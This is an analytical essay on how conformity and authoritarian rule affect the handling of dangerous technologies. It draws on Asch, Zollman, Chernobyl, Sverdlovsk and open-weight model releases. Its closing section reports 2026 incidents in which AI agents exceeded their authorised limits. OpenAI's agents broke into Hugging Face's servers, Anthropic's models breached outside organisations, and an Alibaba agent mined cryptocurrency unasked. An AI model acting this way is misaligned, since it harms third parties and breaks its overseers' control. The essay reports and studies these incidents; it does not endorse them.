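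China's authoritarian government didn't prevent the experiment either. Its guidelines already prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but the penalties were weak. A court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021.

The norm probably prevented some other attempts. In 2019, the biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos too. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he reported no birth in the years that followed. We can't tell how much of the restraint came from the norm, because many countries also had laws against the practice, and the technique was unreliable and rarely necessary.

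Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is 64%. A norm that cuts each laboratory's chance to 1% reduces this to 18%, but if the technique becomes easier and 100 laboratories can use it, the risk rises to 63% even with the norm. A lapse of this kind directly affects a few children, so a norm that most scientists obey still prevents most of the harm. It would prevent far less if a single lapse made the technique available to everyone.

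### Releasing a model's weights

In AI, a single lapse can be impossible to undo. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and many people can modify it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer cannot close a model after opening it, though it can keep a model closed and open it later. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of copies with the safeguards deliberately removed are already available on Hugging Face, a website where people share models.

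The same article notes that developers decide on releases by their own judgement, without shared standards, so their situation resembles the one in the model. In 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for further safety tests. Rivals released open models within weeks without comparable evaluations, so OpenAI's caution did little to limit what was available.

It is hard to judge whether such releases do more harm than good. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get something similar. In the paper's baseline, well-funded attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders about 1.43. After one year, attackers have a 61% chance of having found one and defenders a 50% chance, so an early release would have helped defenders slightly more than these attackers. But small-time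 criminals, who have few other routes, gain almost the full capability from a release. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, and each of the four policies the paper compares, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions.

There is also evidence that open-weight models have benefits. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, advanced closed models mistook some of Hugging Face's attempts to investigate for an attack and blocked them. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

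This uncertainty makes the curse worse. If a release would be harmful, but the evidence is so unclear that each of five developers has a 30% chance of judging it harmless, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them releases it. Restraint by the others then only delays the release. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the new model could exploit.

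More conformity would not necessarily have made developers more cautious. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the next day Xi Jinping, who leads China's authoritarian government, urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, although he also warned about the pace of AI. In the United States, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter asking the government not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Anthropic did not sign, and although its chief executive, Dario Amodei,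 also opposed a ban, eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* quotes his warning that nobody can withdraw released weights.

The letter did not endorse every release, and many of its signatories had a commercial interest. Still, an executive who took his opinions from other companies that month would probably have become more supportive of open weights. Conformity holds people back from a reckless step only if their group already disapproves of it.

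A joint rule could restrain developers more than peer pressure does. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, with each decision depending on how safe the developer has shown the model to be. Somebody would have to set the tiers, and Bostrom and colleagues explain that the people able to take a step may be the wrong ones to vote on it, because those who thought it was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. A vote among frontier developers would exclude anyone who had refused to build such models because of the danger, along with nearly everyone a misused model could hurt. The rule would also have to bind developers who disagreed with it, and in July 2026 no institution had that power over both Moonshot and OpenAI.

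## Does conformity stop people from noticing danger?

A group cannot hold back a reckless member, or agree on a rule that binds everyone, until enough people in it recognise the danger. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that people will sometimes deny what they can plainly see because everyone around them denies it. This suggests a conformist society would be slow to notice a dangerous AI. But scientists, unlike people in a psychology experiment, can share data and repeat tests.

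### Lines and smoke

The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Each participant sat with six to eight others who were secretly working for Asch, heard most of them give the same wrong answer, and then had to answer aloud. His 123 participants gave a wrong answer on 36.8% of these trials. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites a review of 44 close replications in which the average error rate was 25%. Most of those replications used male American students, but later experiments found rates of 25% in Japan and 35% in Bosnia.

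Franzen and Mader repeated the line experiment with about 200 people at the University of Bern. Participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time when the group did, compared with almost never when the group was right. Paying one Swiss franc for each right answer reduced the error rate to 25%. The group also influenced political opinions. When it said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when it said the opposite. Across five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. The participants were mostly young people among strangers, and may never have thought much about the political questions, so experts' considered opinions could be harder to change.

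In an earlier experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, Robert Baron and colleagues gave 90 people an eyewitness identification task and offered some of them $20 for a top score. The money cut conformity by about half, to 15%, on easy versions of the task, but increased it on hard versions. This result is more worrying for AI, because judging whether a new AI system is dangerous is a hard task with high stakes. The sample was small, and other experiments with payments got different results. Still, it makes sense that people pay more attention to their colleagues when they badly want the right answer and can't work it out alone.

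In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how people respond to a possible emergency by letting smoke into a room where participants were filling in a questionnaire. When participants were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When they sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. When three ordinary participants sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups. If all three had behaved as people did when alone, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³).

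This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because adding people made it less likely that anybody acted. In the smoke-filled room, each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and takes their calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Bystander Apathy*, an early post by Yudkowsky, also mentions diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes someone else will go first.

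Eight groups is a small sample, and people do better when an emergency is obvious. Richard Philpot and colleagues watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. A street fight is easy to recognise, whereas smoke might be steam from a faulty radiator. So groups seem to be worst at noticing danger when the evidence is ambiguous.

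### The missing fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applies the smoke experiment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. Yudkowsky observes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since most alarms are false. But people who hesitate over smoke will walk out when an alarm rings. If they hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate more over an alarm. He concludes that they are mainly afraid of looking foolish. An alarm removes this fear because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too.

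Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. Impressive new systems would appear, but people would always be able to argue about what they meant. Even those closest to a breakthrough have often misjudged how near it was. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People further from the work know less, and researchers tend to judge a problem's difficulty by their current tools rather than the better ones they will have in a few years.

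He also doubted that confident statements about AGI being far away came from any real forecast. At one conference, most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that it was far away. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He cited a survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A random subset was asked a slightly different question, when all occupations would be fully automatable, and answered 121 years.

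One reader of the essay pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about a series of increasingly difficult jobs, so they may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent. Another objected that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to. If so, a society could choose a milestone in advance and train people to respond to it, even if the choice were partly arbitrary. Several AI developers have since done something somewhat similar by publishing capability thresholds at which they promise extra safeguards. A conformist society might be good at following drills, but they would help only if someone had prepared one for the right emergency.

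By 2026, the prediction had partly held up. Yudkowsky expected worry about AI to remain embarrassing until almost the end, with heads of major research groups still writing articles against it. But in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In January 2025, Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, said publicly that the pace of development frightened him. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, although many of them were thinking of creativity and relationships rather than extinction.

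He was more accurate about action. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, signed it, and more than 100,000 other people eventually did too. The three company heads who had signed in 2023 did not. So it had become acceptable to say that AI might kill everyone, but there was still no agreement on what to do about it.

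People continued to argue about the warning signs, as he expected. The break-in at Hugging Face clearly showed what AI agents might do, but supporters of open release could cite it in their favour because open-weight models had helped with the investigation. Researchers' forecasts also still depended on how the question was worded. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, the forecast date for machines doing every task had moved to 2047, but the date for automating every occupation was 2116. If the wording can change experts' answers by 69 years, other people will find it easy to accept whichever date their colleagues believe.

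### Worries that people hide

A worry can be common without anybody knowing it if people hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a different preference in public from the one held in private. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why revolutions come as a surprise. People who dislike their government tend to hide this while the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak. A small increase in visible opposition can then bring down a government that seemed solid. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Kuran gives the example of Lenin, who told an audience a few weeks before the Russian Revolution of February 1917 that he would not live to see the great revolution.

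Ten engineers at an AI company might all privately think a new model is unsafe, but differ in how many colleagues must speak up before they will. If the first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs nine, then the first complaint leads all ten to speak up. But if the second engineer needs two instead of one, only the first complains and the other nine stay silent. An outsider would probably take the ten complaints as a sign of a serious problem and dismiss the lone complainer as a crank, even though all ten engineers think the model is unsafe in both cases.

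There are signs of this in AI companies. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. All four signatories who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names. They may have feared losing their jobs rather than their colleagues' good opinion, and people who fear prison have a much stronger reason to keep quiet. Whatever people fear, their silence leads those around them to underestimate how many others are worried.

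Conformity can also hide doubts about the danger. In an office where alarm about AI is the respectable opinion, someone who thinks it exaggerated may keep quiet. A sudden wave of concern therefore shows that people have become more willing to express it, which is not in itself evidence that the danger has grown. But if the danger is real, ten engineers who all hide their concern lose time they could have used to address it.

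### How researchers settle on the wrong answer

Scientists can at least check their opinions against data. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman asked how many of their colleagues' results scientists should see. In his example, four medical researchers compare an old treatment, whose success rate they know, with a new one that is actually better. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, and only work on the new one provides information about it. Two of them try the new treatment, and both get results that point slightly the wrong way. Each has a 40% chance of such a result, so this happens to both 16% of the time.

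| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing only her own result | After seeing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (uses the old one) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B (uses the old one) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C (tries the new one) | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D (tries the new one) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

If they share both results, all four fall below 0.5 and abandon the new treatment for good, because nobody is left to test it. If D sees only her own result, she stays above 0.5 and runs another trial, which may correct the mistake. All four are honest and reason correctly, but they go wrong when they all react to the same bad luck at once.

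Zollman then simulated larger groups thousands of times. In some groups, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, while in others everyone saw all the results. The fully connected groups settled on a treatment much faster, but they chose the worse one more often. He found much the same pattern when he compared every possible network of up to six people. In a sparse network, a misleading run of results reaches only nearby researchers, so a few people elsewhere continue to test the better treatment.

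*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) shows why it would be bad advice to tell AI researchers to talk to each other less. Zollman's result depends on the two treatments being almost identical, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. In groups of six researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group fell to about 2 percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it effectively disappeared at 53%. It also shrank when there were more researchers or more data. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment and the fully connected group did so 99.1% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

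Some questions about AI safety may fall in the difficult range. If a model fails catastrophically once in ten thousand uses, a small batch of tests will barely distinguish it from a safe one. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that researchers usually can't know beforehand how difficult their problem is, and dense networks do better in other versions of the model. They argue that running more trials or adding researchers is a better remedy than cutting communication. It also helps if some people keep testing options they don't currently favour, which members of a conformist profession may be reluctant to do.

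It also matters whether people share their data or only their conclusions. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) describes a game in which people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. You are fourth and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two red, so his draw and yours combined are tied or favour red. You say "red", and so does everyone after you, for similar reasons. The whole line can be wrong even though the pooled draws would have given the right answer. Laboratory groups do waste information in this way, though some players follow their own draw, which helps those after them. An AI developer that publishes its test results is therefore more useful to others than one that only announces that its model passed.

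### When people also want to agree

None of Zollman's medical researchers cares about fitting in. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, gave simulated scientists that wish. Each compares an ordinary option, A, with a better one, B. She values option A at

*k*(*a* − *b*) + her estimate of A's success rate,

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of her neighbours who last chose A and B, and *k* is the strength of her wish to conform. Option B's value has the same form with *a* and *b* swapped. She therefore chooses B only if she thinks its success rate is higher than A's by more than 2*k*(*a* − *b*).

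Suppose all five of her neighbours use A. If *k* is 0.0005, she switches once B looks more than half a percentage point better. If *k* is 0.1, B would have to look more than 100 points better, which is impossible, so no evidence can change what she does.

Random networks of ten scientists chose between option A, with a 50% success rate, and option B, with a 55% success rate. When the wish to conform was very weak, the whole group ended up using B 96% of the time. When it was stronger (*k* = 0.1), this fell to 55%, barely better than chance. With five options and *k* = 0.5, groups found the best one 19% of the time, about the same as picking at random. Without conformity, they found it more than 88% of the time.

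At *k* = 1, all ten scientists behaved alike in 99% of the simulations, but they also agreed on which option was better in only about 16%. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this to Charles Maitland, a physician in the 1720s who knew that variolation, a deliberate mild infection with smallpox, protected people from the disease, but hesitated to perform it in front of English doctors. Their other example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who introduced hand-washing at a Vienna maternity clinic in 1847. Around 10% of the mothers there had been dying of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% in the clinic next door. The death rate fell sharply, but other doctors refused to adopt the practice. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that conformity may not be the whole explanation, since Semmelweis's theory contradicted what doctors believed about disease, and they may have thought he was a quack.

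A model by Aydin Mohseni and Cole Williams, which Weatherall and O'Connor summarise, gives more reason for hope. Its agents hear each other's opinions rather than data, but they know that a speaker may only be conforming and give the opinion less weight. In the long run they always discover the truth. In the short run, conformity makes their statements less informative, especially when everyone is linked to one central person. Weatherall and O'Connor assume less sophisticated agents, who can stay wrong permanently. Even if Mohseni and Williams are right about how people reason, people may discover the truth too late if a dangerous AI is only a few years away.

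### When the warning becomes the norm

Conformity can also spread a good idea. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu saw variolation in Turkey and brought it to England, where physicians strongly resisted it. In 1722, she persuaded Princess Caroline, the wife of the future George II, to have two of her own daughters inoculated. The practice then spread quickly among the nobility.

This can happen so fast because, in the formula, neighbours' choices can outweigh a scientist's own judgement. If four of her five neighbours have already moved to B, and *k* is 0.1, she will join them even if she thinks B is up to 60 percentage points worse. A conformist society would therefore bring along sceptics whom no argument could persuade. This is valuable when a single holdout can cause a disaster, as with publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Conformity can also save time. In some of Weatherall and O'Connor's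 ring networks, it led everyone to use the better option in at least 25% fewer rounds, with little loss of accuracy. Copying the majority can also improve people's judgement if their first opinions are independent and they have no other way to share what they know.

But the same pressure protects whatever norm is already in place, so it matters a lot who sets that norm. Princess Caroline influenced many people and had less need than most to please them, whereas the person at the centre of an ordinary network is under pressure from everybody. At *k* = 0.1, simulated groups arranged in a ring chose the better option 87% of the time, but this fell to 57% when the ring had an extra person linked to everyone. In AI, a few executives, famous scientists and heads of government hold something like this central position. If they take a warning seriously, a conformist society will follow them quickly.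 A dictator may be better placed than any of them to change the norm very quickly, if his officials are willing to risk telling him that he should.

Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that people resist the consensus more readily when they would suffer for following it. Smallpox was spreading through London when Caroline made her decision, whereas Semmelweis's colleagues were not the ones dying. An AI developer's staff would also suffer in a global catastrophe, but that risk is distant and uncertain, while a colleague's disapproval is immediate. Many people may therefore conform until an accident makes the danger obvious.

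Suppose most people in an independent-minded society accept the first warnings after three years, and nearly everyone acts on them four years later. In a conformist society, most people take eight years to accept the warnings, but nearly everyone acts within one more year. If the danger becomes irreversible in year eight, the first society acts just in time, in year seven, and the second acts too late, in year nine. But if the people who set the norm in the conformist society are convinced after one year, that society acts in year two, five years before the other. The conformist society could also act first without wise leaders. If a recoverable accident convinced most people in both societies in year two, the conformist one would act in year three and the independent-minded one in year six.

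## Can a government that punishes bad news build a dangerous technology safely?

A dictator can order a whole country to take a danger seriously, but only if somebody tells him about it. His subordinates may decide that telling him is riskier than staying quiet. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called one version of this problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so he can't know how much support he has. Wintrobe (2001) was writing about political survival, but the same fear could keep a ruler from learning that a reactor or an AI system is unsafe.

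### What a favourable report is worth

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) begins with Nicolae Ceauşescu, who ruled Romania until December 1989. He stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting the usual cheers, but the crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead.

In their model, people always show support for a popular ruler. They also show support for an unpopular one with probability *q*, which rises with repression. If *p* is the chance that he is popular before anyone shows anything, then after seeing support he should believe he is popular with probability

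*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The same formula works for safety reports. Suppose a ministry's new reactor has a 40% chance of being safe, and its engineers always report a safe reactor as safe. If they would also report an unsafe reactor as safe 10% of the time, a favourable report should raise the ruler's confidence that the reactor is safe from 40% to 87%. If they would do so half the time, his confidence should rise only to 57%, and if they would do so 90% of the time, only to 43%.

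The ruler in the model knows that people lie to him. In a very repressive regime, he ignores displays of support and mobilises his security forces anyway, which costs little extra because he already pays them. He is most vulnerable when repression is moderate. In that case, if he probably wasn't popular to begin with, he may gamble that the support is real while his opponents gamble that it isn't. Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that repression doesn't always make a ruler less secure, because although it hides rebels from him, it also helps him defeat them.

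That consolation doesn't apply to engineering. Police can deter a revolt the ruler hasn't noticed, but they can't stop a reactor from overheating. The equivalent precaution would be to treat every reactor as unsafe whatever the engineers report, and few rulers would pay for that. In the model, a partly rigged election can also help a dictator because his victory discourages the opposition, but partly rigging a safety test doesn't make the reactor any safer.

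### Checking the reports from space

It is hard to measure how much people lie to their rulers, but economists can measure how much governments exaggerate in public. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with satellite records of light at night. Light tends to increase as an economy grows, and a statistics office can't easily fake it. If governments were equally honest, the same increase in light should go with about the same reported growth everywhere, after accounting for other differences between countries.

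Martinez compared reported economic growth with satellite measurements of night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and he estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, gives the example of a government that reports 2.7% growth when the true rate is 2%. After ten years at those rates, an economy that had grown by 22% would appear to have grown by 31%.

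An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), tested whether the gap arose because autocracies differ in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity or the quality of their statistics offices, and found that none of these differences explained it. The gap was larger before elections and in years of low growth, when governments had more reason to exaggerate. It appeared in investment and government spending, where the figures rely on the government's own data, but not in private consumption or trade, where outsiders can check them. It was also missing in countries that had signed up to a strict International Monetary Fund reporting standard, although honest governments may have been more willing to sign.

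None of this proves that rulers are misinformed, because a dictator may publish one figure and privately keep a more accurate one. But the draft also cites evidence that Chinese provincial officials exaggerate growth to the national government. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. Officials can face much greater pressure. After the Soviet census of 1937 gave Stalin an unwelcome result, his government executed the officials in charge. The next census, in 1939, reported a larger population.

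### Soviet genetics and the Chernobyl control rods

Under Stalin, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and claimed that farmers could change a crop's heredity by changing its environment. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, opposed him. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In 1948, Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had approved his views, and genetics nearly disappeared from Soviet universities until the mid-1960s. His errors were hard to detect from harvests, which also depend on weather and soil. He also collected many of his results through questionnaires to collective farms, whose managers had good reason to report success.

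By the time of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the government no longer shot people for bad results, and some engineers did pass on a warning. The International Atomic Energy Agency's revised account, *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), describes a flaw in the rods that operators lowered into the reactor to shut it down. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons, which slows the reaction, and a length of graphite attached below it. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, the emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction there.

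Engineers discovered this effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer informed the other plants that had reactors of this type and promised to correct the rods, but never did. The plants also didn't adopt the temporary precautions he recommended. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur. Nearly all of them occurred at Chernobyl during a test, and the shutdown was probably a decisive factor in the explosion, though the IAEA's experts thought this might never be known for certain.

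A 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant had already revealed weaknesses in the same type of reactor. Chernobyl's operators didn't know what had caused that accident. Their director, Viktor Bryukhanov, said so when the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, questioned him. The notes of that meeting, the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986*, also record that the energy ministry's leadership had not discussed nuclear plant safety since 1983. Chernobyl had 104 emergency shutdowns over five years, and its director earned double pay for meeting the electricity quota.

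Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev asked why he had first heard about the radioactive cloud from the Swedes. One official replied that he had reported it immediately. Another said that his republic, Belarus, had received nothing. A deputy minister from the ministry responsible for the reactor's design insisted that the reactor was safe if operators followed the rules, and Gorbachev accused him of trying to conceal obvious facts. Even though Gorbachev was asking for bad news, he had trouble getting it. The ministry was protecting its reputation, and the country had no independent regulator or free press to contradict it.

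Gorbachev did learn about the rods at this meeting. The head of the government's investigation told the Politburo that the rods could make matters worse as they entered the core. But when Soviet experts explained the accident to an international meeting in Vienna the following month, they left this out. The scientist Valery Legasov had admitted to the Politburo that the reactor fell short of Soviet and international requirements. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), he said in Vienna that the designer's only guilt was failing to foresee the operators' "awkward and silly acts". Western analysts then found it hard to reproduce the power surge in their calculations, so they looked for another cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

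### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet government hid the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk for much longer. In April 1979, spores escaped from a military laboratory there, apparently because maintenance staff had not replaced a filter. At least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead. They mapped where 66 victims, including some who survived, had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the laboratory. Animals had died in six villages farther out along the same line. Airport weather records show that the wind blew in that direction on Monday 2 April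 and hardly ever during the rest of the month.

The secrecy also affected the emergency response. Doctors gave out antibiotics and vaccinated thousands of people, but posters warned residents about uninspected meat, and police at checkpoints burned it. Boris Yeltsin, then the region's Party chief, later said the military and the KGB had lied to him about the cause. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), he said that the defence minister was ordered to scrap the facility, but that the work moved to another region.

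In October 1979, about six months after the leak, an émigré newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident. Yeltsin did not admit the truth until 1992. In the meantime, the cover story persuaded some capable people. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later led the investigation, called the meat explanation "completely plausible" in 1988. American intelligence analysts had rejected it years earlier, but other scientists had reason to doubt the analysts, whose accusation about a different Soviet-backed weapon had not withstood scrutiny.

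At Sverdlovsk the bad news reached the head of the KGB and the defence minister, but not the people living downwind. A dictatorship can therefore keep its ruler well informed and still leave doctors, operators and local officials without the facts they need.

### What protected the physicists?

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. tetraspace's blog post *Alignment to Evil* questions the hope that dictators are too proud to solve AI alignment. It argues that a ruler who fires people for gloomy reports will probably fail at a precise technical problem, but notes that Stalin, who promoted Lysenko, also hired competent nuclear physicists.

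The Soviet Union nearly suppressed modern physics as it had genetics. Party philosophers attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as bourgeois idealism, and officials planned a conference for March 1949 to condemn them, but the government cancelled it. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway recounts a story that Igor Kurchatov, scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, warned Lavrenty Beria, the former secret-police chief who ran it, that giving up these theories would mean giving up the bomb. Stalin supposedly told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, since they could always shoot them later. The story may be embellished, but it is consistent with the conference's cancellation.

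The physicists had two advantages that the geneticists lacked. A failed bomb test would be obvious, so no official could hide it with a questionnaire. Soviet spies had also supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which the Soviet team largely copied, so Beria could check his scientists' results against the American ones instead of trusting the scientists.

AI resembles the bomb in that its capabilities are easy to demonstrate. Engineers can show anyone, even a suspicious minister, that a model writes working software. It is much harder to show that the model will behave when nobody is checking. The protection the physicists had would therefore help a dictator get a capable AI more than a safe one. A dictator has a strong personal interest in AI that obeys him, and he might reward engineers who found signs of disobedience, but he would have to convince them in advance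 that he would.

The bomb project succeeded only as a weapons project. Its plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals, dumped radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers downstream drank from. On 29 September 1957, a tank of waste at the plant exploded. Officials moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area without explaining why, and the government didn't acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

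### Iraq and Libya

Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi's Libya both tried and failed to build nuclear weapons. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that rulers like these ruin such projects by interfering with the experts. All seven countries that started a serious weapons programme before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. By Hymans's count, only three of the ten that started later had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. He attributes much of the difference to management. Many of the later programmes were in states where power depended on personal ties to the ruler, and scientists there could not rely on their professional standing to protect them.

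In Iraq, for example, the police jailed Jafar Dhia Jafar, one of the country's leading nuclear physicists, after he protested against the regime's arrest of a colleague. Saddam Hussein released him after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and Jafar went on to lead the weapons programme. After being jailed for protesting, he had good reason to be careful about what he told Saddam.

In *Unclear Physics* (2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues almost the opposite, that Saddam and Gaddafi supervised their programmes too little. Both had weakened their states' institutions to prevent rivals from using them, so they lacked officials who could tell whether scientists were making progress. In Iraq, scientists could pursue their own priorities and put off difficult decisions. Libya was worse off because Gaddafi had dismantled so much of the state that few people in it could run a complex project.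 Much of the equipment Libya had bought abroad was still in crates when he abandoned the programme in 2003.

The two accounts disagree about what the ruler did wrong, but in both he had no reliable way of learning from his own experts. Iraq was also set back by Israel's bombing of a reactor, export controls that made the necessary parts harder to buy, and defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea, one of the most personal dictatorships in existence, tested a bomb in 2006. Mao's China tested one in 1964, and Hymans credits senior officials who shielded the scientists from political campaigns. Present-day China has far more engineers and far stronger institutions than Iraq had, so these cases are a warning about rulers who weaken their own institutions rather than about every autocracy.

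### Democracies hide failures too

Eleven days after the explosion at Mayak, a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb, finished an inquiry within weeks. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was trying to persuade the United States to share its nuclear secrets and feared that Penney's findings would put Congress off. He published a shorter account and withheld the full report, which came out in January 1988.

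The British public waited about 30 years for the full report on Windscale, and the Soviet public waited about 32 years for an admission about Mayak. But although the British government hid the embarrassing details, it warned people within days that milk from nearby farms was unsafe, and eventually banned it across some 500 square kilometres. The CIA also received reports of the Mayak explosion for years without publishing them.

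Warnings also get lost in democracies without anyone ordering a cover-up. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers. No warning reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania before a very similar fault led to a partial meltdown there in March 1979. This closely resembles what happened with the Chernobyl rods. The difference came afterwards. Within seven months, a presidential commission published an account of the missing warning, and the industry then changed its training and procedures.

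### Who revealed the AI incidents of 2026?

The AI incidents of 2026 give a more recent test of how quickly bad news comes out, at least in the United States. Hugging Face was attacked on July 11–13 and was the first to disclose it, on July 16. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published its findings on August 26, 44 days after the attack ended, alongside separate reports from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI.

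Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The public therefore learned of the earliest incident at least three months after it happened. OpenAI was quicker in September. According to the Press Trust of India, one breach of the company's restrictions happened on September 20, and OpenAI had reported it by September 25.

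In another case, Reuters relayed a September 28 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had found the problem and acted on it, but outsiders first learned the reason from the press.

These cases show that bad news can get out by several routes, which the Soviet system lacked, but not that most of it gets out. Nobody can calculate the average delay for incidents that remain secret, and a company has little choice about admitting its part once its victim has gone public.

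Chinese developers have published some work of this kind, but far less. *Let It Flow*, a technical report from the end of 2025 by researchers connected with Alibaba, describes an agent called ROME that mined cryptocurrency during training without being asked to. The company's own security alerts revealed the problem. The researchers reported it in a long paper about training methods, with no announcement comparable to Anthropic's.

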